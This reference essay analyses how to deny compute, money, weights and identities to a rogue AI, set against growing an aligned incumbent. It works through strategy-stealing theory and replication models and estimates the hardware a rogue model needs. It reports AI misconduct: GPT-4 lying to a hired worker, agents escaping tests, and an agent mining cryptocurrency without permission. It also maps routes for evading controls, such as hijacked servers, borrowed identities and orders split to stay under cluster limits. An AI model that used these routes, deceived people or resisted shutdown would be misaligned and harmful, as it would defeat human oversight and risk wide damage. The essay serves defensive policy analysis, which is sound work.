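# Denying resources to rogue AI as an alternative to outgrowing it

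## What denial means and what a rogue AI would need

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends no person or organisation has authorised and that its operators no longer control. A program that a fraudster directs is therefore not rogue, however much damage it does, and neither is a misbehaving program that its company can still switch off. The press uses the word more loosely, mostly for agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who traced a fleet of stray agents to tests on Tencent's cloud, counts an agent as rogue when it acts outside the bounds of its task, according to *Rogue Chinese bots*, an opinion column in Mint from October 2026. Sceptics object that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 were working toward goals that people had set, according to Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet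 takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The sceptics have a point under the narrower definition, because an agent that breaks rules to finish an assigned task has exceeded its authority, but its operators may still be able to stop it.

Defence planners have little practice with rogue AI as an adversary. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor that existing doctrine misses because it focuses on human opponents. The developer's own safeguards may not help much once the AI is running outside the developer's systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority, whoever deployed them can no longer apply the available controls.

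That leaves two broad lines of defence. In the growth strategy, an incumbent AI or its owners gain resources fast enough to stay ahead of any rival. The incumbent is an aligned system, meaning one that acts as the people responsible for it intend, and it is already deployed with more resources than a later rogue system starts with. Denial means stopping a rogue AI from getting or keeping machines, money or accounts, without the incumbent acquiring more for itself.

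The case for growth rests on the fact that resources help with almost any goal. Nobody can know in advance what goals a rogue AI would pursue, but *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes a statistical tendency for the best strategy to include keeping options open and acquiring resources, across a wide range of goals. It cites a hide-and-seek experiment in which simulated agents scored points only for hiding or for finding one another, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them into barriers. If an incumbent AI declines to gather power while a rogue AI gathers it, the rogue AI can catch up.

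Some arithmetic makes the worry concrete. Suppose the incumbent AI holds L times the resources of the rogue AI, the rogue AI's holdings grow at a continuous rate r, and the incumbent AI's at a rate g. When r is larger than g, the rogue AI draws level after a time

t = ln(L) / (r − g).

If an incumbent AI has a million times the resources of a rogue AI but stops growing, and the rogue AI doubles its holdings every month, the time t it takes the rogue AI to catch up is about twenty months. Defenders can lengthen t by raising the incumbent's growth rate g, which is the growth strategy, or by lowering the rogue AI's growth rate r, which is denial. If r falls to g or below, the rogue AI never catches up. Constant rates are a simplification, since a growing rogue AI would run into limits and attract attention. Theorists discuss the underlying question more generally in terms of the strategy-stealing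 assumption, the claim that for any way an unaligned AI can gain long-run influence, a human group of similar size has an analogous way to gain as much.

Growth is also risky, because even when an AI system accumulates power for good reasons, its overseers may have misjudged it. Grey and Segerie note that empowering AI might disempower humans. Denial appeals to people who would rather avoid that risk, provided someone can carry it out.

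### What it takes to keep running

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself and spread without human help. Grey and Segerie divide it into earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly divides it into obtaining compute (the chips and machine time used to train and run AI systems), replicating onto that compute, and keeping access to it. A rogue AI needs six material things, and different parties control each.

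A rogue AI needs its model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The developer controls these as long as it keeps them secure. Nobody controls the weights of an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

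Chips are harder to get. Most AI work runs on GPUs, processors that companies sell as hardware or rent out by the hour. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also notes that many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on such companies for compute. Barnett observes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the key equipment and memory. This concentration favours denial, but less than it first seems to, because the 29% of compute outside the five companies is enormous compared with what one copy of a model needs, and Epoch's data do not cover every owner.

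Electricity and hosting (a rack, cooling, a network connection) usually come with the chips. Data-centre operators and utilities control them, but a tenant who rents a GPU by the hour never deals with the utility. Power supply is therefore a separate barrier mainly for someone who runs their own hardware at scale.

Control over income is the most scattered of the six. A rogue AI could earn money by selling services, if clients and online marketplaces allowed it, or steal money, which only the victims' security could prevent. Banks, card networks, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges control the means of payment it would need to buy compute. It could set up a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's approval, but exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money generally means going through a company that can refuse.

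Finally, a rogue AI would need identities and human helpers. Governments issue identity documents, while banks, telephone companies and cloud sellers decide how closely to inspect them. In 2025 Grey and Segerie listed identity verification among the few areas where AI models still fell short of full replication, along with setting up lasting copies and getting past realistic security. A willing or deceived person can help where the AI falls short. Grey and Segerie describe a test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

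A system that can break into other people's computers may not need to acquire most of the resources on this list separately. A hijacked server comes with chips, electricity and hosting, which the rightful owner unknowingly pays for. Sellers and banks therefore see no new customer or payment. Every form of denial that works through legitimate markets has this gap, and its importance depends on how many suitable machines a rogue AI could seize and how long it could keep them.

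### Ending, capping and outpacing

Discussions of stopping rogue AI often conflate three aims. The most demanding is to destroy every copy. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting frontier AI development, considers this close to impossible once weights have spread. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, along with saved checkpoints, and nobody can prove to others that all of them are gone. He cites a RAND report that considered high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down global internet infrastructure, and he doubts that even those would suffice, since some data centres have shielding. Denying resources would not eliminate a copy stored on a disconnected drive, because it needs no income or account.

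A more modest aim is to cap the total scale of the rogue population. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. A cap of a few thousand GPUs would therefore leave many copies running but still, for a while, prevent the rogue AI from training a successor at the frontier. The cap would become less effective over time because the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, by a factor of three to sixty according to estimates Barnett collects. If the number of GPUs fell at the same rate, a training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 1,100 in two years on the low estimate and about three on the high one.

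The remaining aim is to keep rogue copies from growing faster than everyone else, which is what lowering r in the formula above means. This is the aim on which denial competes directly with the growth strategy. It could be met even if a rogue population survived for years and expanded, so long as its share of the world's resources did not rise.

For a population that pays its own way, growth turns on the replication threshold, the point at which each running copy pays for, on average, exactly one further copy before someone shuts it down. Let s be what a copy earns per day after its running costs, T the number of days it survives, and c the cost of setting up another copy, including the account and the identity. The average number of successors is then

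R = sT / c.

The running population grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In an invented example, a copy that clears $20 a day and needs $400 to set up a successor must survive twenty days to replace itself. If providers find and close such accounts after ten days on average, each generation is half the size of the one before. Defenders can also make accounts more expensive, which raises c, or make payment harder, which can raise c and cut s. The main attraction of denial as a policy is that none of these measures has to be perfect. The calculation leaves out theft of compute, which can bring c close to zero, and dormant files, which can start a new population after the old one has died out.

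The same finding can therefore seriously undermine one aim and barely affect another. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter and therefore a second-hand source, reports that Anthropic researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. If models can run on household electronics, policing data centres cannot eliminate every copy. But the boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 34,000 a day, which is very little output for $825 of hardware. A rogue AI population confined to such devices would persist and, at present speeds, compete poorly.

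### Where a rogue AI might come from

An outside gate is a check run by a party other than the model's developer. Whether such a gate can reach a rogue AI depends on the AI's origin.

A frontier model might be stolen, or might copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. It would then need hardware to run on, and if it rented that hardware, it would face the same checks as any other cloud customer. Denial is best suited to this case, because the model is large and starts with no hardware, bank account or legal identity. However, Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for a monitoring regime aimed at training to cover, so the checks must apply to smaller purchases as well as very large ones.

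An open-weight model that a person sets loose is a harder case. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. A person who deploys one has a passport, a credit card and perhaps a GPU at home, so the order will pass an identity check, although the check still creates a record of whom to pursue afterwards. The system becomes rogue only when its owner loses control of it or abandons it, but by then it may already hold working accounts. It may also never have needed accounts. The "Skynet" agent that Symantec caught in a decoy server in 2026, described in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, had human operators and left its victims to pay for the computing.

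The third possibility is a system that misuses compute inside the company that built it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the agents then in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust, and it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, but they could redact material or withdraw silently before approving any, so the finding depends partly on what they chose to show.

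Outside controls can't block this kind of deployment, because the AI rents nothing, pays nobody, and runs on chips owned by a company that passed every check when it bought them. Only the company's own monitoring, or an inspector with access to it, could detect the AI. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a small example, an experimental agent linked to Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency without permission.

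### The instruments, and the shortage of direct evidence

Denial in practice comes down to four instruments:

- Chip and cloud rules limit who may buy AI chips or rent them remotely as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the trade name for computing power that a cloud company leases over the internet.
- Customer checks oblige a seller to find out whom it is dealing with before it hands over hardware or machine time.
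- Rental monitoring has GPU providers watch for suspicious patterns of use after the customer is in.
- Payment controls let banks, card networks and exchanges refuse, delay or freeze the money that pays for everything else.

Customer checks come from banking, where they are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules. A bank collects a name, an address and an identity document, compares them with official registers and sanctions lists, and asks a company who ultimately owns it. Under stricter versions, the bank also asks what the account is for and checks again if the activity stops matching the answer. A cloud company could do the same before it leases out a cluster. An AI system has no passport or face, so it would have to steal an identity, forge one, or find a person willing to lend theirs. Human criminals routinely do all three. A KYC rule makes an account harder, but not impossible, to get,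 and it leaves a trail for investigators.

It is hard to say how well any of this would work against a real rogue AI, because by mid-November 2026 nobody had documented a large and lasting rogue population. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. When outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, some people suspected AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the explanations that emerged were a network-capacity problem, a router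 installation and a software bug, with no reported evidence of malicious activity.

The clean record should reassure people more about large populations than about small ones. Detection has been slow even where a company or an evaluator was supposed to be watching. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* put the delay in the cases known by August 2026 at several days or more, with some taking weeks or months. Mint reports that the volunteers who found the agents on Tencent's cloud said there were probably more undiscovered fleets. To judge whether denial would work, researchers have to reason from related cases instead of this record, such as criminals who launder money past bank checks or models that copy themselves across a laboratory network. These comparisons are imperfect because the criminals have real passports and the laboratory networks often have deliberately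 weak defences.

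## Formal arguments on whether a cautious AI must match a rival's growth

There are few real cases to learn from, so the claim that a cautious AI must keep pace with a rival rests mostly on theory. Much of that theory goes back to a result about games that Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, each player picks an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative and the shares add up to one, so whatever one player gains, others lose. The games are also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes.

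Suppose a coalition with 99% of the players faces an opposing coalition with 1%. The large coalition can split into 99 groups, each the size of the opposing one, and have every group play the opponents' strategy. If that strategy involves random choices, each group randomizes independently with the same probabilities. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 groups, including the opponents, expect the same share of the prize, so the large coalition expects 99%. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the majority doesn't need to understand the world better than its opponents.

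The theorem guarantees no more than that, and a smaller majority can get less than its share of the players. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and the smaller group splits the prize. Two players form a coalition and choose different colours. If the other three form a coalition and split two and one, the smaller group contains one member of each coalition, so the three get half the prize. If all three choose the same colour, they get nothing. A commenter under Taylor's post noted that in some games even coalitions of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half.

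Taylor herself saw a bigger problem with applying the result. The majority can copy a strategy only if it knows what the strategy is, and the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances. For example, someone who grew rich from a particular mine has not shown people elsewhere what to do. Taylor suggests treating a strategy as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan, but she says it isn't obvious how to infer such a strategy from another agent's behaviour.

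### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, applies this reasoning to AI. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. By Taylor's argument, humans can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future, provided that they can do what the AI does, which is the strategy-stealing assumption. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need flexible influence, in the form of money, compute and standing that they can use later.

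The word "stealing" comes from game theory and is misleading here. Christiano explained in the comments under his post that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its plan, rather than watching the unaligned AI and imitating it. This partly answers Taylor's worry about reading an opponent's strategy, but it requires the aligned AI to be as good at planning as the unaligned one.

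The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of gaining resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and keep the profits. It is less plausible for manoeuvres that exploit the rules of a particular institution, such as a parliament with obscure procedures that favour one set of values. Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. He concludes that it "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason from while looking for ways it fails.

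In Taylor's proof, the majority keeps its 99% by having all 99 groups play the opponent's strategy. If the opponent is accumulating resources as fast as it can, they must do so too, and a majority that does not grow has no guarantee of keeping its share. On its own, the argument therefore supports growth over denial.

### Advantages a cautious side cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment, in which people can build capable AI but not aligned AI, and so cannot use AI to gather influence for themselves. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of the failures into three groups: some goals make influence easier to gather than others do, the real world isn't zero-sum, and humans care about more than long-term influence.

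Human fragility gives an unaligned AI one advantage. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck ecosystems that people depend on. An aligned AI has to keep people alive and can't make an equivalent threat against paperclips. However, Christiano notes that the unaligned AI may also be more vulnerable in some ways, because values that exist only in machines depend on complex infrastructure. Denial tries to exploit this dependence, since an AI system can't run without a machine, while people can survive for a time without data centres or payment processors.

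Bargaining creates a related problem. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot make the same threat because it would be threatening what it values most. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is but can imagine it being a big deal. Increasing the majority's share from 99% to 99.9% would help little, because the remaining 0.1% could make the same threat. Denying the minority the means to carry out the threat would help, if those means are expensive enough for someone to control.

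A reckless AI can also use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious one must refuse. Christiano plays this down because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident, though he says this depends on technology and could change. Recklessness may still matter more to the growth strategy than his estimate suggests, because an incumbent AI that has to match a reckless rival's growth is under pressure to take the same risks, which would add to the danger the rival already poses.

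Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. If an unaligned AI with 1% of all resources uses everything it has to gain that influence, and people use only a tenth of what they have, Christiano says it would not be surprising if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence. The AI commits 1 unit and people commit a tenth of 99, or 9.9, so the AI's share is 1 / 10.9, about 9%.

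Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. That is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth once and let it grow as fast as the AI's. But if they keep consuming most of their income, the AI's advantage grows every year. If both sides earn 10% a year on what they own, and the AI reinvests all its earnings while people reinvest a tenth of theirs, the AI's wealth grows at 10% a year and people's at 1%. The AI then catches up after about 51 years.

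Christiano's remedy is for the majority to take back the advantage, for example by taxing savers. Similarly, he argues that if people have strong preferences about how they acquire resources, an agent without such preferences could pull ahead unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Both remedies rely on the cautious side's power to set the rules rather than its ability to keep up.

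### The cost of deferring to people

In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, objected that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences also inherits the user's mistakes. The objection applies directly to a cautious incumbent, because safety researchers often want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge. Dai argued that such an AI waits for a person to work out which resources are worth having, while an unaligned AI plans for the long term with superhuman skill.

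He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person can see that the opponent is taking better positions on the board, but knowing this doesn't help unless the person hands every move to an AI that plays directly to win. On this view, the more closely the owners of an incumbent AI control it, the less competitively it can play.

Christiano replied that Dai was reading "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an instruction such as "start a car company". The AI would be free to use everything it knows about which resources will be useful. The preferences that count are those a person would have on reflection, and these can include remaining in control. An AI acting on these preferences could choose investments its user would never have thought of, while leaving the user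 in charge of the proceeds.

The reply addresses the chess example by letting the AI choose the moves. But as Dai pointed out later in the thread, an AI that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running may resist when the user tries to switch it off. Christiano accepted that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, for robustness, even where people would not prefer it on reflection. An incumbent restricted in that way would presumably compete less well in some situations. Under the growth strategy, owners who let the incumbent compete more freely therefore depend more on its judgement of what they want.

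Denying resources to a rogue AI depends less on long-range planning than outgrowing it does. A bank has to recognise the AI to refuse it an account, but it doesn't need a better twenty-year plan. This only partly answers Dai's objection, because a superhuman planner would also be good at disguise.

Dai also said that if strategy-stealing turned out to be false or too hard to achieve, it would make more sense to try to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, either by gaining a big enough advantage to take over the world or by getting the world's governments to coordinate.

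### Stopping a minority

Taylor's theorem shows that copying an opponent is enough for a majority to hold its share, but not that copying is necessary. Christiano ends his post by saying he thinks a large coalition of humans is not limited to strategy-stealing in practice, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". He spends one sentence on the idea and does not explain how the majority would do it. Still, the theory leaves room for denial. If the majority can shut a rogue AI out of markets and machines, a cautious AI can grow slowly, or not at all, without giving it control of the future.

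Another theorem in Taylor's post gives the idea some formal support, although she did not prove it for that purpose. It concerns a game in which each player picks one of many actions, and only those who picked the most popular action share the prize. A majority coalition can choose an action at random and have all its members play it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. An outsider can share the prize only by guessing that action, and with a thousand actions to choose from, the guess succeeds one time in a thousand. A coalition with just over half the players can therefore take almost all of the prize by keeping its choice secret.

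Exclusion of this kind needs more discipline than copying does. Taylor observes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so it is implausible that a large coalition could keep a shared secret. Her copying argument still holds, because the 99 groups act independently and need no common secret, but the password game fails because one leak lets the outsiders in. For denial, the equivalent of a leak is a cloud company that skips its checks or a person who rents out their identity.

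The majority also has to agree to act. Christiano lists as a possible failure that unaligned AIs, with goals that are easy to state formally, will form coalitions more easily than humans with vague and differing aims. He thinks existing ways of sharing resources and power make this manageable among people who broadly trust one another. Denial may require less agreement than joint investment, because coalition members only have to agree on whom to refuse. But it also gives each member a reason to cheat, because a member can profit by secretly selling to the excluded customer.

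Rohin Shah, another researcher who commented on the post, questioned its starting point. He agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep 99%, and could do better by coordinating to shut down unaligned systems. But he wondered how the world would get there, since he usually worried about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway. He found the 99% case more plausible if several parties have powerful AI, have mostly solved alignment, and someone still creates an unaligned system by accident or malice. Denying resources to a rogue AI instead of outgrowing it makes sense mainly in that situation.

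### A model of growth and removal

A small model, which is this reference's own, shows how denial and growth trade off. Let a rogue AI's resources grow at a rate g before losses, let denial remove them at a rate d, and let everyone else's resources grow at a rate h. (In the earlier catch-up formula, r was the rogue AI's growth after losses, which is g − d here, and g was the incumbent's growth.) The ratio of rogue resources to everyone else's then changes at the rate g − d − h, so the rogue AI's share falls when

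g − d < h.

Denial can change either term on the left. Customer checks that keep a rogue AI from renting machines lower g, and closing its accounts or seizing its funds raises d.

If the inequality fails, the rogue AI catches up sooner than the starting shares suggest. Suppose it starts with 1% against 99% and doubles each year relative to everyone else. It reaches parity after log₂ 99 doublings, or about 6.6 years. A starting lead ten times as large would delay parity by only another 3.3 years, while halving the difference in growth rates would delay it by another 6.6. The larger lead helps less because the time to parity grows only with the logarithm of the lead.

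The term h applies to society as a whole, so the incumbent AI itself need not grow. Suppose the world holds 1,000 units of resources, of which a static incumbent AI has 10 and a rogue AI has 1. Denial reduces the rogue AI's growth to 10% a year, while the rest of society grows at 20%. After about 23 years, the rogue AI has 10 units, as many as the incumbent. But society as a whole has grown a hundredfold by then, so the rogue AI's share has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%. Someone who compared only the two AI systems would miss this decline and conclude that caution had failed.

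This works only if society can use its wealth to restrain the rogue AI when it needs to. Resources held by people who don't know about the AI, or who profit from selling to it, add to h without helping to restrain it. The rates also affect one another. A richer society gives a rogue AI more customers to serve and more machines to hijack, so a higher h may also raise g. And d is unlikely to stay constant, because a growing rogue AI attracts more attention but also gets more practice at avoiding it.

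### The replication threshold

The same reasoning applies to a population of copies that cover their own costs. Suppose each copy earns enough to fund 0.02 new copies a day (s / c in the earlier formula for R). Each copy must then run for 50 days on average to replace itself. If defenders shut copies down after 40 days on average, each leaves 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 successors and the population dies out, but at 60 days each leaves 1.2 and the population grows.

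Shutting copies down 20 days sooner therefore makes the population shrink instead of grow, but the change is slow. If the risk of shutdown is the same every day, a population whose copies last 40 days on average takes about 139 days to halve. If it starts with 1,000 copies, it will set up about 4,000 more before it disappears. If copies last 60 days on average, the population doubles about every 208 days.

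In the growth model's terms, g is 0.02 a day and d is one divided by the average lifetime of a copy in days. A population shrinks only below the replication threshold, but it can lose share even while growing. If everyone else's resources doubled every year, a rogue population whose copies lasted 52 days on average would grow but lose share. It would gain share if they lasted longer than about 55 days.

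A small population can die out by chance. Even when copies last 60 days, a population that begins with a single copy dies out five times in six, because the first few copies may happen to be shut down early. If it begins with ten copies, it dies out about one time in six. These figures assume that copies survive or fail independently, and copies of the same model may not. A provider that learns to recognise one copy could shut down many at once, and every copy could use a trick that fools one provider.

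The average lifetime of copies across providers can also be misleading, because a population that can choose where to run will collect at the most lenient provider, and its growth will depend on how long copies last there.

Limits on enforcement also create a tipping point. Suppose investigators can shut down at most ten copies a day, however many exist, and each copy produces an average of 0.02 new copies a day. At 500 copies, the ten shutdowns offset the ten new copies. Investigators can shrink a smaller population, but a larger one keeps growing, and ten shutdowns a day remove a smaller and smaller fraction of it. Denial therefore has to begin early, or its capacity has to grow with the number of copies.

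### Withholding what the AI wants

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when a rogue AI would choose to leave people enough to live on, whereas the models so far are about containing one. He models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants a resource that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He analyzes a series of games, each of which puts people in a worse position than the last.

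In the first game, people can still punish theft. Thompson's examples include capping the AI's electricity and compute and cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than be punished, so it trades if the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if people are better off punishing the theft than tolerating it. A rogue AI that takes a little from each of many victims could therefore escape punishment, since no single theft would be worth punishing.

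Next, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move their production to a rival's territory. After that, even this exit is closed. In both games the AI can take everything now, which gives it S today but only s in each later period because people leave or stop producing. Or it can take a moderate amount T in every period. Let δ be the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the present one. It holds back when

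δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 10 for S, 6 for T and 2 for s, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

In the last game the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it cannot be motivated by a steady income. People respond by producing only what they need to survive, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can get more only by paying for goods before people make them. It does so if the value it places on the next period, relative to the present one, is at least the value of ignoring people divided by the value of trading with them. If ignoring them is worth 3 and trading is worth 5, this threshold is 60%. A less patient AI leaves people alone at subsistence.

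Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. Withholding production is a form of denial that requires no access controls or inspections. But it relies on the strong assumptions that people will act together, put up with poverty, and make something the AI cannot make more cheaply for itself.

Thompson answers the last point with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than people at everything gains by leaving routine work to them and using its own processing power elsewhere. However, comparative advantage does not guarantee a minimum value for human work. If the land and energy that keep people alive are worth more to the AI than anything people produce, it does better by taking those resources, and the games do not include that choice. For an AI that needs nothing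 from humans, Thompson suggests that people might offer it something in return for limiting the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

The patience condition also makes it harder to combine this approach with active removal, because an AI that expects to lose its machines soon has more reason to take what it can today. If an AI with a δ of 0.9 faces a one-in-two chance of shutdown each period, its effective weight on the next period falls to 0.45, below the 0.5 needed for restraint in the numerical example. The effect would be weaker if the AI cared about what its surviving copies achieved, since the population might outlast any one copy.

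### Harms that need few resources

All the arguments about shares, from Taylor's theorem to the growth model, assume that influence is roughly proportional to resources, but some harms are not. The engineered plague in Christiano's discussion of fragility would be just as deadly if its maker owned a thousandth of 1% of the world. In the example of the static incumbent, the rogue AI's share fell by a factor of ten over 23 years, but its holdings rose from 1 unit to 10. If a catastrophic attack required 5 units, the rogue AI would have enough after about 16 years, while its share was still falling. To prevent that, defenders would have to control the particular materials the attack requires or keep the rogue AI's holdings below a fixed amount, which is harder than keeping them below a fixed share.

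Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, makes this imbalance between attack and defence central to his case that well-behaved AI systems might fail to stop bad ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) He adds that people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and he doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. These measures resemble denial more than growth. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is less pessimistic and recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. It still finds the balance uncertain enough that an existential threat could remain after researchers had solved alignment. If a small attacker can do irreparable damage, having a large incumbent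 or shrinking the rogue's share of resources is not enough protection.

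## Estimates of the compute a rogue AI could obtain and would need

Whether a rogue AI could survive, or grow large enough to compete, depends on how much compute it needs and how much it can get. Several AI safety researchers argued about this online in 2024, after one of them warned that an AI able to copy itself and adapt to obstacles would be almost impossible to get rid of. A sceptic answered that such a system would exist at the fringes of society, with people constantly trying to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models while using far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would also have to fool law enforcement. The sceptic thought a superintelligence could do all this but doubted that a model of roughly human ability could.

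Another researcher replied that the world might struggle to shut down every rogue AI of about human ability, even with a concerted effort. But the researcher conceded that rogue AIs might not get even 5% of all GPUs, and that the world could shut them out of most of the supply. The AIs' position would probably worsen over time, as manufacturers and sellers took more care over newer and better chips.

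The two were mostly talking about different aims. The sceptic doubted that rogue copies could keep pace with the leading companies, and the other researcher doubted that anyone could eliminate every copy. Both can be right, but their positions leave open how large a rogue population could get before resource denial held it back.

They disagreed more directly about what would happen if the leading companies slowed down, because a rogue AI would then fall behind more slowly. The sceptic argued that a world that could coordinate a big slowdown could also throttle rogue AIs. A third participant thought that cutting rogue AIs off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies, and guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

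### Running one large model

The participants also estimated the minimum hardware a rogue AI would need to run. One participant assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the weights take up 10 terabytes. The H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory and usually comes in machines of eight. Sixteen of these machines would barely hold the weights. The estimate uses twenty, or 160 GPUs, which leaves nearly 3 terabytes for the text the model is working on.

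The machines work like an assembly line. Each holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation for a token, and passes an intermediate result to the next machine. That result is a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes at one byte each. A link that carries 1 gigabyte a second can therefore pass along

10⁹ / 32,768 ≈ 30,000 tokens a second.

The estimate halves this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use of the link.

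The GPUs also have to keep up. The assumed model is sparse, meaning that each token uses only some of the parameters, in this case a quarter. A model performs roughly two operations for every parameter it uses, so each of the twenty machines performs

2 × 10¹³ / (4 × 20) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

At 15,000 tokens a second, that is 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight H100s have a theoretical peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ in this format, so the link would limit the machines to 20 to 25% of their capacity, which is still enough to do useful work.

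The researcher who made the estimate called a 1 GB/s link borderline but thought it would probably work, and warned that the numbers were a hasty reconstruction from old spreadsheets. They were calculated, not measured in a test. If they are roughly right, the cluster would process about 1.3 billion tokens a day, compared with the 34,000 a day that Banyan Hill's newsletter reported for a model running on 15 television boxes. At an assumed 50 tokens a second per agent, the cluster could run 300 agents at once.

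The result depends heavily on connection speed. One gigabyte a second is ordinary inside a data centre, but a fast home connection of 1 gigabit a second carries only an eighth as much. Over such connections, the same twenty machines would process about 1,900 tokens a second and use 3% of their capacity. Distance also adds delay, because a model writes one token at a time and each token has to pass through all twenty machines before the next can start. If every hop took 50 milliseconds, an agent would produce one token a second. A rogue AI could still run many slow agents at once, but it would be paying for GPUs that sat idle most of the time.

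Sparser models increase this waste. If each token used a sixteenth of the parameters instead of a quarter, the link would carry the same number of tokens but the GPUs would do only a quarter as much work, and utilisation would drop to about 6%.

Many models are much smaller. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at one terabyte, for which two eight-GPU machines are enough. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. It would be far less capable than a frontier model, but the card's owner could run it without renting hardware.

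### What a ban on large clusters would miss

A rule that covers only large clusters would miss the 160-GPU cluster. Suppose a government banned unlicensed clusters of 10,000 GPUs or more, about the lower end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The 160-GPU cluster is about a sixtieth of that size. A rogue AI could also assemble it from twenty separate orders for one eight-GPU machine each, provided the machines had good enough connections to one another. To catch those orders, a rule would have to cover purchases of a single machine, which universities and start-ups commonly make.

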